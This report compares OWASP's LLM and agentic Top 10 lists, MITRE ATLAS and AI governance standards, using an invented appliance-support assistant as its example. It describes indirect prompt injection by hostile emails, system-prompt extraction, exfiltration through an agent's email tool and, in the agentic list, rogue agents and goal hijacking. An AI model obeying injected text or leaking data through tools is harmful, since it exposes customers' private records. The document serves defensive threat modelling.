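# Using OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and governance standards together for AI security

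## What each kind of AI security framework describes

AI security frameworks are public reference documents that help organisations describe and reduce the dangers of running artificial intelligence systems. Three kinds are in common use. Risk lists name what can go wrong in an application, and the best known come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Attack catalogues, chiefly ATLAS from the American research organisation MITRE, record how attackers behave. Governance standards set out what an organisation that follows them must do and be able to show. Examples are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

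A company that runs a chatbot may encounter all three kinds of framework in the same month if a tester's report cites OWASP, a threat analyst's briefing cites ATLAS, and an auditor uses ISO/IEC 42001. The documents overlap but do not describe the same things, and the word "risk" can mean something different in each.

### LLM applications, agents and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows from it. An LLM application is software that uses such a model. Its developer usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, which the application places before the user's text. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This lets the model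 answer from this week's price list, for example, without retraining.

An agent is an AI system that can call tools and take actions over several steps. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes this as a loop in which the software acts on the model's output, for example by running code with details the model has filled in, and then feeds the result back to the model as new input. The developer may also let the model choose which tool to use, as OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* explains. Text that reaches an agent can therefore lead to an action, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

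An LLM receives data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who can insert text into the data can try to give the model instructions, an attack called prompt injection. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects data. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, thinks a complete remedy for prompt injection is unlikely because the attack exploits what the model is meant to do.

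In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the application's main user and enters the hostile text personally. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the application will read later, such as a web page or a shared document, and doesn't need to use the application. The two can be hard to tell apart when someone emails a support address, because the sender is a kind of user but the application fetches the email as material to work on. OWASP treats a malicious incoming email as indirect injection in its example of a mailbox assistant, and this report follows that usage. Definitions also differ over intent. NIST writes about attackers, but the definition in OWASP's 2026 list, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, also covers legitimate users whose input changes the model's behaviour in ways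 the developer did not intend.

### Five things that "AI risk" can mean

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines risk as the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability, together with the severity of the impact if it does. In everyday usage, people use "an AI risk" much more loosely to mean any of five separate things.

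OWASP's example of a mailbox assistant illustrates all but one of them. A developer builds an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email, and chooses a plugin that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker sends an email whose text tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker's address.

- The weakness is the sending function, which the task does not need. It exists from the day the developer installs the plugin, whether or not anyone exploits it. A tester who demonstrates it in this particular assistant has a finding.
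- The attacker's action is writing and sending the email.
- The harm is private information in a stranger's hands.
- A control is a safeguard, technical or organisational, that someone can put in place and check. OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. It also suggests limiting the rate of outgoing mail, which would not prevent the leak but would reduce the damage.
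- A management requirement is a duty that falls on the organisation, for instance that a named person reviews an assistant's permissions before launch and keeps a record of the decision. OWASP's entry contains nothing of this sort.

Any of these can occur without the others. OWASP treats excessive agency as a weakness regardless of what makes the model malfunction. A hallucination (something the model makes up and states confidently) can trigger the same unwanted action as an attack. Misinformation, another entry in the OWASP list, can cause financial loss without an attacker. A company can approve a bad plugin even when it meets a requirement to review permissions, and a careful developer can choose a good one without any such requirement.

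Even a single framework can mix these categories. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten headings of OWASP's 2026 list in order, and the first three are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Prompt injection is mostly something an attacker does, sensitive information disclosure is a harm, and excessive agency is a weakness. OWASP has good practical reasons to rank them together, since a development team has to worry about all of them. But anyone who reads the ten as entries of one kind will struggle to match them with entries in other frameworks.

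### Who publishes the frameworks, and for whom

OWASP, known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, now publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications and a companion Top 10 for Agentic Applications through its GenAI Security Project, an open community. The current LLM list is dated 3 August 2026, and OWASP (2026) recommends it to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. It describes what can go wrong in an LLM application but does not try to be complete. Each risk entry explains a problem, gives attack scenarios and suggests mitigations, and the order of the entries reflects both expert judgement and records of real incidents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's own framework, credits both lists with turning scattered research into categories that teams can test, but criticises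 them as narrow in scope and hard to turn into specific controls. The 2026 LLM list partly addresses the criticism about controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it arranges mitigations for sensitive information disclosure in tiers, so that a team can adopt them step by step. The Top 10 lists are separate from OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a 384-page guide to AI security, although people sometimes cite both as "OWASP".

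MITRE, which runs research centres with US federal funding, publishes ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE (2023) describes it as a "living knowledge base" of attackers' methods, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, the specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. ATLAS sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, the goals they pursue at each stage, and techniques, the methods for reaching them (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). MITRE intends it for security analysts and for people who build or install AI systems, to use in threat assessments, red teaming and reporting new attacks. Companies that face such attacks help to write it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen contributors to the latest round of work,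 including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks. ATLAS also covers AI systems other than language models. One of its case studies describes an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million.

Governance standards set out what an organisation must do about its AI systems and what it can show to prove it has done so. They come from official and international standards bodies, and their main readers are managers, compliance staff and auditors. NIST, a US government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0), which is separate from its taxonomy of attacks. According to NIST, the framework's govern function applies to all of an organisation's processes for managing AI risk, while the other three functions, map, measure and manage, can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. ISO/IEC 42001:2023,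 from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records by which an organisation runs and improves its handling of AI. Security is only part of what governance standards cover. NIST's list of what makes an AI system trustworthy also includes safety, privacy, fairness and the ability to explain results.

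OWASP describes what can go wrong, MITRE ATLAS describes how an attacker would make it happen, and governance standards describe what the organisation must do and show.

### The example system

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how someone could attack a system. Cheah cites four questions central to it: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Cheah places ATLAS under the question of what can go wrong. No published framework can describe what a particular company is working on, so the company has to describe its system itself.

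The running example is an invented support assistant at a company that sells household appliances. A customer emails to ask why a spare part has not arrived. The application passes the email to the model along with the system prompt. The model generates requests for the customer's record and then for the company's rules on late deliveries, and the application fetches both. The model uses them to draft a reply, which the application sends. The assistant is therefore both an LLM application and an agent. Its parts are ordinary: a model, data sources, tools, and code that connects the model to other systems.

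| Component | What it does | Access and permissions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Receives customers' emails | Anyone can write to it; the assistant reads every message | Customer support |
| Application code and system prompt | Assembles the model's input and carries out the tool calls the model requests | Holds the login details for every tool | Software engineering |
| Language model | Chooses the next tool call or drafts a reply | Sees whatever text the code passes to it; cannot reach company systems except through the code | An outside provider; software engineering manages the contract |
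| Document store | Supplies passages from manuals, refund rules and internal repair notes | The assistant can read every document in the store | Knowledge management |
| Customer records | Supply orders, addresses and past complaints | The assistant can read all customers' records through one shared account | Sales operations |
| Email tool | Sends messages from the support address | Any recipient, inside or outside the company; no human approval | IT operations |
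| Activity log | Stores tool calls and sent messages | The code can add entries but cannot delete them | Security team |

The head of customer support is responsible for the assistant as a whole. The compliance team has listed it in the company's register of AI systems, with one sentence on its purpose and nothing about its permissions.

### One permission, seen through each framework

The assistant needs to send replies only to the customer who wrote in, but its email tool will send a message to any address without a person reviewing it.

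A developer using the OWASP list would file this excess permission under LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency (LLM06 in the 2025 edition). That entry applies even when there is no attacker. For example, the permission could cause harm if the model confused two customers with the same surname and sent one of them the other's order history. ATLAS has no technique for that mistake because it catalogues what adversaries do.

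ATLAS can add the order of events. An outsider must first get text in front of the model and induce the model to act on it before they can use the email tool to carry data out of the company. An analyst who knows this sequence can watch for the early steps instead of waiting for the last one. The OWASP list is less useful for this purpose. According to *Securing AI Systems* (2025), the list's 2025 edition is not intended to categorise attackers' tactics and techniques in detail.

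Neither document would show that nobody at the company decided the tool should have this reach. The engineers connected it with its default settings, IT operations assumed that customer support had agreed, and the register records no decision. A governance standard makes this gap a problem that someone has to solve, because it requires responsible people, an assessment and a record. But it doesn't identify the list of permitted recipients as the source of the trouble. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for models offered as an online service, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the review's own security goals. It found that the controls in the standard's Annex A address all but one of those goals only at the level of the management system.

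The company could therefore sign off on the permission without anyone working out what an attacker, or a model making a mistake, might do with it. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) similarly reports from its own work that teams without a shared vocabulary for threats often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

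## The OWASP lists: what can go wrong in an application

The Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 is a natural starting point for the engineers who built the support assistant. It has 122 pages, up from 46 in the 2025 edition, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security testing company Citadelo. The one-line meanings in the table draw on two close readings of the document, one by Respan, which sells testing software for AI agents, and one by Eric (2026), *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, on a Taiwanese technology site. The last column applies each entry to the support assistant.

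| Risk entry | What goes wrong | How it could appear in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend | A customer's email contains instructions that the model follows |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who should not have it | A reply includes another customer's address |
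| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs | The email tool sends to any address without approval |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | An outside model, dataset or software component is unsafe, or is not what its supplier claims | An update to the document search software contains hostile code |
| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts data that the model learns from or that the application retrieves | A planted refund rule in the document store changes the answers customers get |
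| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | Nothing effectively limits use of the model, so costs soar or the service fails | A flood of long emails sets off thousands of paid model calls |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | A person or program relies on output that is believable but wrong | The model promises a refund that the company's rules do not allow |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | An outsider extracts or reconstructs material that the application shows only to the model | A customer gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt |
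| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search expose or distort what the application retrieves | A search for a customer's question brings back a confidential repair note |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | A staff web page runs code contained in a drafted reply |

Some entries are broader than their names. According to Respan, sensitive information disclosure covers every channel through which data can leave, including logs, the details a model fills in for a tool call, and the time a response takes. The support assistant's activity log stores sent messages, so it needs the same care as the replies. Hidden context exposure replaces an older entry about system prompts and also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. Eric notes that OWASP wants developers to assume outsiders will discover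 all of this context. Developers should keep passwords out of it and never rely on it alone to decide who may do what.

The ninth entry concerns embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software finds related passages by looking for embeddings that are close together. An attacker can abuse that search without giving the model any instructions, for example by reconstructing a private text from its embedding, so OWASP lists this entry separately from prompt injection.

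OWASP acknowledges in a diagram that the list mixes attackers' actions, weaknesses and harms. Eric describes the diagram as three concentric rings, with ways into the system on the outside and impacts at the centre. The middle ring holds amplifiers, which turn a small failure into a large one: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Attacks move inwards, while defenders work outwards from the impact they can least tolerate. The rings are not strict categories, since a compromised tool, for instance, can make excessive agency the starting point of an attack.

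### What an entry contains

The excessive agency entry lists three causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The mailbox assistant's unneeded sending function is an example of too much functionality. Citadelo illustrates the other two causes with a similar tool. The tool has too many permissions if it can send messages as any user, because it does not run under the account of the person asking. It has too much autonomy if it sends messages without anyone's confirmation.

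The support assistant does have to send email, so the same test gives different results. Its permissions are excessive because the email tool accepts any recipient and the shared account can read every customer's record. Autonomy is harder to judge. Having a person approve each message about a late spare part would remove most of the reason for having an assistant, but the company might want that approval for any message that promises money.

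*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an attack scenario listed under prompt injection that closely fits the support assistant. The attacker plants text in a low-privilege channel that the system trusts, such as a support ticket or feedback form. The model reads the text and acts with its own, greater privileges, so it can copy out a database that the attacker could not open. In the support assistant, the channel is the mailbox, and the greater privileges come from the shared account and the email tool.

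Most mitigations for excessive agency work outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine suggests giving the model fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool and fewer permissions. Respan adds that rule-based code should check each privileged request again when the application carries it out. For the assistant, the email tool could refuse to send to any address except that of the customer who wrote in. The model could still be fooled into requesting a different address, but the request would fail.

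All ten entries reflect the same thinking. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project leaders advise teams to stop trying to build a model that resists all manipulation and instead build a system in which a manipulated model cannot break anything important. Its article draws on an interview with the list's founder, Steve Wilson. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth supports this approach because permissions can follow fixed rules even though a model's behaviour does not. He points out that an agent that can reach one record does far less damage than one that can reach the whole database.

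Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, fears that the industry will misread the advice. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that adding approval steps won't make an agent secure, because its behaviour is new each time it runs, whereas traditional software is fixed and reviewers can inspect and approve it. Maccherone prefers systems that detect failures quickly and adapt, and thinks that restricting an agent's freedom also limits its ability to repair its own weaknesses. This objection is strong against controls that try to judge in advance whether a plan is safe, but much weaker against the recipient check, which only compares two addresses.

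### How OWASP arrived at the order

OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions by practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also used records of real incidents. ReversingLabs describes the process in some detail.

1. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI.
2. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to read the records. They found 6,639 with enough detail to sort, or 86% of the total. The other 1,075 dropped out.
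3. It combined the incident record with a vote by practitioners, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

The project leaders favoured the vote because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people who work on these systems. They explained that the data, with a quarter of the weight, can move an entry by a tier where perception and evidence are far apart, but can't rewrite the list by itself. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

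The vote matched the record on sensitive information disclosure, and Citadelo reports that OWASP has the most confidence in that entry. The vote and the record also matched closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. The text of the excessive agency entry changed little between editions, and NTTデータ先端技術 concludes that a long-expected danger has now shown up in practice.

The practitioner and incident rankings differed most on two entries. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation finished seventh overall because practitioners ranked it near the bottom, while it ranked near the top by incidents. That was the widest gap on the list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the OWASP document.

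The obvious way to combine two rankings is to average each entry's positions:

score = 0.75 × position in the vote + 0.25 × position by incidents

The entry with the lowest score would come first. Prompt injection missed the top ten on incidents, so it ranked eleventh there at best. The table includes two possible positions for it. Sensitive information disclosure is assumed to have come second on both counts and excessive agency third, which would fit both the reported agreement and the published places.

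| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Weighted average | Published place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 2.0 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) | 3.0 | 3 |
| Prompt injection, if 11th by incidents | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, if 12th by incidents | 1 | 12 | 3.75 | 1 |

On these figures prompt injection would have come third. The assumed positions could be wrong, but changing them doesn't help much. If sensitive information disclosure came fourth on both counts, it would score 4.0 and fall behind prompt injection. But it would stay second overall only if the category that practitioners voted second came tenth or lower on incidents. That would be another striking disagreement between votes and incidents, and none of the accounts of the document mentions it. So OWASP almost certainly did not take a plain average of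 positions.

An average of scores could give the published order, because scores preserve how far apart the entries are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompt injection gets 100 points in the vote and 5 for incidents, while sensitive information disclosure gets 70 and 80. The weighted totals are 76.25 and 72.5, so prompt injection ranks first. If sensitive information disclosure had 80 points in the vote, it would rank first with a total of 80. The leader in the vote stays ahead as long as its lead there is more than a third of its deficit on incidents.

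ReversingLabs, Invicti and Respan all give the weights but no formula. The mention of tiers might also mean OWASP first sorted the categories into broad bands. Either way, nobody can recompute the order from the positions OWASP has disclosed, and a reader shouldn't treat the difference between fourth and fifth place as a measurement.

### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". According to the document, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

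Working defences may well be part of the reason for the low incident count, but the count can't show this. It includes only attacks that succeeded and became public, so it would be the same whether defenders stopped ninety-nine of a hundred attacks or there was only one attack and it worked. A proper test would compare organisations with strong and weak defences, or compare successful attacks with blocked ones. Invicti goes too far in saying that the low count means the defences are working. Citadelo also goes too far in saying that attackers exploit prompt injection less and less often in live systems, because a single total can't show a trend.

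OWASP's other advice is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. In the document, OWASP tells developers to assume that the model will be fooled, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their methods faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, developers must rely mainly on limiting what a fooled model can do. But those limits are also the remedy for excessive agency, and recorded incidents of excessive agency are common enough to support its third place. The teams that have these incidents may be the ones without limits, but then they should be having prompt injection incidents as well.

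Some of the missing incidents may be filed under other categories. Suppose a hostile email makes the support assistant send a customer's order history to a stranger. If the public report mentioned only the leak of personal data, a classifier would reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure. If the report focused on the unrestricted email tool, the incident would look like excessive agency. It would count as prompt injection only if someone had found the hostile text and described it. Vulnerability databases may also miss an attack on one company's own assistant, because they mainly record flaws in products that many organisations use.

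Misinformation, by contrast, needs no attacker, and anyone who sees the wrong answer can report it. That may raise its count, but the high count could also reflect a real change in how people use models. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, points out that a confident wrong answer can now go straight into other tools and code. Invicti gives a hypothetical example in which a developer's assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer loses three hours to it. Teams that still think of misinformation only as a user believing a chatbot may therefore underrate the risk.

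More broadly, Patel argues that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm in public. It makes sense to keep defending against prompt injection without taking the low count as proof that the defences are good.

### When the model becomes an actor

OWASP published the companion Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, although CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes that the edition itself is dated 2026. Its entries use the prefix ASI:

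- ASI01:2026 Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve.
- ASI02:2026 Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
- ASI03:2026 Identity and Privilege Abuse: someone exploits the accounts and permissions that the agent holds or inherits.
- ASI04:2026 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: the agent relies on an unsafe outside tool, component or other agent.
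- ASI05:2026 Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs code that nobody intended it to run.
- ASI06:2026 Memory and Context Poisoning: false or hostile material in the agent's memory distorts its later decisions.
- ASI07:2026 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents.
- ASI08:2026 Cascading Failures: one fault spreads through connected agents and systems.
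- ASI09:2026 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve or believe something because they trust the agent too readily.
- ASI10:2026 Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its intended purpose and keeps acting.

The 2026 LLM list sets out its boundary with the agentic list. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application, while the agentic list applies when the model becomes an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. Many real incidents fall on the boundary, and OWASP advises teams to read both lists.

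The two lists overlap on excessive agency (LLM03:2026), which is in the component list although it concerns what a model can do with tools. Invicti reports that this entry and unbounded consumption both refer readers to the agentic list. One workable distinction is that LLM03:2026 covers the power an application gives an agent, while ASI02:2026 covers how the agent uses it. The support assistant's unrestricted email tool comes under LLM03:2026 as soon as an engineer connects it. If the assistant then sends someone a stranger's order history, ASI02:2026 applies. Misuse could continue even after the company restricted the tool, because the assistant could still send the right customer a damaging message.

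Not every agentic entry applies to this assistant. ASI07:2026 does not apply because the assistant works alone, and ASI05:2026 is unlikely because it has no tool for running code. ASI06:2026 would matter more if the company later let the assistant remember earlier conversations, since one hostile email could then affect replies to other people. When several entries describe the same event, a team should record one finding with several labels. Otherwise a single hostile email could appear in a report as four separate problems.

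### OWASP's other guidance

The GenAI Security Project has a separate publication called GenAI Data Security (DSGAI). The LLM list spreads data problems across several entries, with a leaked address under LLM02:2026, a corrupted document under LLM05:2026 and a search that ignores access rights under LLM09:2026. DSGAI focuses on the data itself, so it may suit the knowledge management and sales staff who own the support assistant's documents and customer records. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps the list's entries to nine frameworks, including DSGAI.

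The AI Exchange is OWASP's long guide to AI security. Readers use it for advice on protecting a system rather than for a ranking. OWASP describes the guide as constantly evolving and says it shaped both the international security standard ISO/IEC 27090 and a draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. The Exchange's contributors work closely with formal standards bodies, so companies may later encounter some of its content in a standard.

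Other OWASP documents supplement the Top 10 lists. The AI Testing Guide sets out methods for checking whether a system has a given weakness, and the GenAI Red Teaming Guide covers testing by simulated attack. In September 2026 OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to help organisations enforce limits on agents while they run.

### From a list to decisions about one system

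An entry's rank in the Top 10 reflects votes and incidents from many systems, so it is a poor guide to how likely or harmful the problem is in any one of them. Improper output handling comes last in 2026, but a company that lets a model write commands for its database should probably put it near the top. Patel told ReversingLabs that the entry fell from fifth place because everything above it had become more urgent, so the drop doesn't mean the problem became safer. The entry's scope grew, and now includes programs that automatically fetch links from a model's output.

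Respan suggests going through the ten entries and naming the feature of the system that makes each one possible. For the support assistant, the mailbox allows prompt injection, the email tool and shared account create excessive agency, and the document store allows poisoning. An entry with no matching feature may be irrelevant, or the team may have forgotten part of the system. The team can then ask which outcome would do the most damage. An appliance company would probably worry more about a leak of all its customers' records than about a week of high model bills, so it would fix the shared account before setting spending limits, even if both were easy to do.

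The entries also leave the team to design its own controls. "Reduce the agent's permissions" is good advice, but nobody can check that it has been done until the team decides which permissions to reduce, on which account, and by when. The control for the assistant would be the recipient check in the email tool, with a named owner and a test that tries to send a message to an outside address. One such control can serve several entries. Eric went through the mitigations for all ten and found that six call for the same few measures: minimal permissions, authorisation outside the model, and checks at the point where other software uses the output. Of the other four, supply chain and poisoning need checks on where models and data came from, unbounded consumption needs spending limits, and misinformation needs ways to verify the model's output.

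A Top 10 list is also not a certification. Respan notes that OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body and that it presents its documents as awareness and guidance, though auditors and corporate buyers often treat them as a baseline. The AI Exchange advertises an AI security certification, but a company doesn't earn it by working through the ten entries.

When a supplier claims to have tested against the OWASP Top 10, the buyer therefore needs to ask how. A tester who can only send emails to the support assistant can try prompt injection and may get it to disclose data, but can't check where the model came from or who edited the document store. If the test report still lists supply chain and poisoning as passed, those results give the buyer no information about either risk. Respan recommends that test reports mark such categories as untested.

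## MITRE ATLAS: how attackers behave

The OWASP lists describe problems one at a time, but an attacker usually has to take several steps in succession. ATLAS gives each step a name and an identifier.

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a data file that programs can read. The July 2026 release of the file, *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, along with case studies. A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique, and a mitigation is advice on preventing or limiting attacks. The tactics roughly follow the order of an attack.

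| Tactic | What the attacker wants | Example of a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning | AML.T0006 Active Scanning |
| Resource Development | Accounts, equipment or tools to attack with | AML.T0008 Acquire Infrastructure |
| Initial Access | A first foothold | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| AI Model Access | A way to reach the model | AML.T0047 AI-Enabled Product or Service |
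| Execution | To run hostile code or instructions | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection |
| Persistence | To keep the foothold | AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions | AML.T0105 Escape to Host |
| Defense Evasion | To avoid detection | AML.T0068 LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| Credential Access | Account names and passwords | AML.T0083 Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
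| Discovery | Knowledge of the system's inner workings | AML.T0084 Discover AI Agent Configuration |
| Lateral Movement | Control of neighbouring systems | AML.T0091 Use Alternate Authentication Material |
| Collection | To gather the data worth stealing | AML.T0085 Data from AI Services |
| AI Attack Staging | To tailor an attack to the target model | AML.T0043 Craft Adversarial Data |
| Command and Control | To send orders to a compromised system | AML.T0108 AI Agent |
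| Exfiltration | To get data out | AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Impact | To disrupt, damage or discredit the system | AML.T0029 Denial of AI Service |

Real attacks skip some tactics and repeat others. Defenders can't see some steps, because an attacker can do much of the staging on a private copy of a model. Reconnaissance may leave a trace. In one of MITRE's examples of active scanning, which fits the support assistant, the attacker emails a company's service address and studies the reply for signs that an agent runs the inbox.

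Case studies link the techniques to specific events. Each has an actor, a target, a date and a type, either Exercise or Incident. In one exercise, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks altered samples of malicious network traffic until their own detection model stopped recognising them. By contrast, one incident records a real attack, in which an unknown person flooded a virus-sharing platform with mutated copies of a single ransomware program.

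### One record, field by field

The entry for indirect prompt injection, the attack most relevant to the support assistant, is short enough to read whole.

| Field | Content | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051.001 | AML stands for adversarial machine learning. T0051 is the technique, LLM Prompt Injection, and .001 the sub-technique |
| Name | Indirect | Makes sense only beside the parent's name |
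| Description | The attacker's text reaches the model through a separate data channel, such as a database or website | Decides whether an event belongs here |
| Dates | Created 25 October 2023, modified 27 May 2026 | Show whether an older mapping needs another look |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI | The kinds of system the attack applies to |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | The strength of the evidence |
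| ATT&CK reference | None | MITRE lists no counterpart in its older catalogue |

AML.T0051 has two other sub-techniques. AML.T0051.000 Direct covers an attacker who interacts with the model directly. AML.T0051.002 Triggered covers hostile text that an event activates, and MITRE elsewhere lists incoming email as such an event. A hostile message to the support assistant therefore fits both Indirect and Triggered, and an analyst can reasonably record both.

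ATLAS uses four platform labels for its techniques. Predictive AI covers systems that classify or score things, such as a malware detector. Generative AI covers models that produce content, and Agentic AI covers agents that act. Enterprise covers the ordinary computing systems around them. Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques, 27 apply only to agents, and more than a quarter carry only the Enterprise label.

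Filtering the catalogue to the two labels that describe the support assistant would exclude relevant attacks such as AML.T0012 Valid Accounts (the use of stolen logins), which is an Enterprise technique. The assistant's application code holds the login details for every tool, so a thief who obtained them could read the customer records without writing a prompt.

The platform labels also contain mistakes. MITRE labels AML.T0091.001 Web Session Cookie only as Predictive AI, although its description is about chat histories and agents' control panels. A program that picks techniques by platform would miss this one for the chat and agent systems it describes.

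### Where ATLAS joins ATT&CK

ATT&CK, which ATLAS is modelled on, is much larger. Its enterprise section has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. The same release added techniques that involve AI, so the division between the two catalogues is changing.

ATLAS records connect to ATT&CK through references to its entries. All the ATLAS tactics except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have one, which makes 14 of 16. Only 37 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques have one. For example, AML.T0049 Exploit Public-Facing Application refers to T1190 in ATT&CK, because breaking into a web server works the same way whether or not there is a model behind it. An analyst who follows the reference finds ATT&CK's advice on detecting the attack, which a security team may already have put into practice.

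Linked entries in ATLAS and ATT&CK are not necessarily equivalent. ATLAS describes Defense Evasion as avoiding AI-enabled security software, which is narrower than the ATT&CK idea. ATT&CK has also split its version of the tactic in two, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains. Some links look like errors. AML.T0106 Exploitation for Credential Access and AML.T0107 Exploitation for Defense Evasion both point to T1211, although ATT&CK has a separate entry, T1212, for credential theft. Anyone who builds a mapping from these references should compare the names as well as the numbers.

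MITRE describes ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations, while ATLAS also includes attacks that have only worked in a laboratory. Readers need some way to distinguish these from the rest.

### What maturity tells a team

The maturity field does this job. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), it gives the level of evidence behind a technique's use:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
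- Demonstrated: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration against a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The July 2026 file has 18 Feasible entries, 92 Demonstrated and 68 Realized, so attackers have used about 38% of the catalogue. The share is lower for the 27 entries that concern only agents, of which eight are Realized, 16 Demonstrated and three Feasible.

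A team can use the levels to decide what to test first. Applied to a few techniques that the support assistant is open to, they give this order:

| Technique | Maturity | What it would mean for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized | The email tool carries customer data to an outsider |
| AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated | Someone sends hostile text to the mailbox |
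| AML.T0051.001 LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated | The model obeys that text |
| AML.T0034 Cost Harvesting | Feasible | A flood of emails runs up the bill for the model |

The order is sensible, but the first row is weaker evidence than it may appear. An attacker can get data out by hijacking a legitimate tool through prompt injection or by supplying a malicious one. The real case that MITRE cites in related entries is of the second kind, a malicious email tool that stole its users' messages. The Realized label on AML.T0086 is therefore not evidence that anyone has stolen a company's data by emailing its support assistant. ATLAS rates the maturity of each technique separately, and a chain of techniques may be less proven than any single technique in it.

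Maturity is also a poor measure of likelihood. Sending a flood of emails takes little skill, and cost harvesting may be rated Feasible only because nobody has reported a case in enough detail. Maturity doesn't measure severity either.

Labels can also lag behind events. MITRE marks AML.T0052.001 Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, yet its description cites reports of real frauds, including one that allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A team that hid everything below Realized would miss this technique. It seems safest to use the field to prioritize work and to read a technique's description before dismissing it.

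### How agents entered the catalogue

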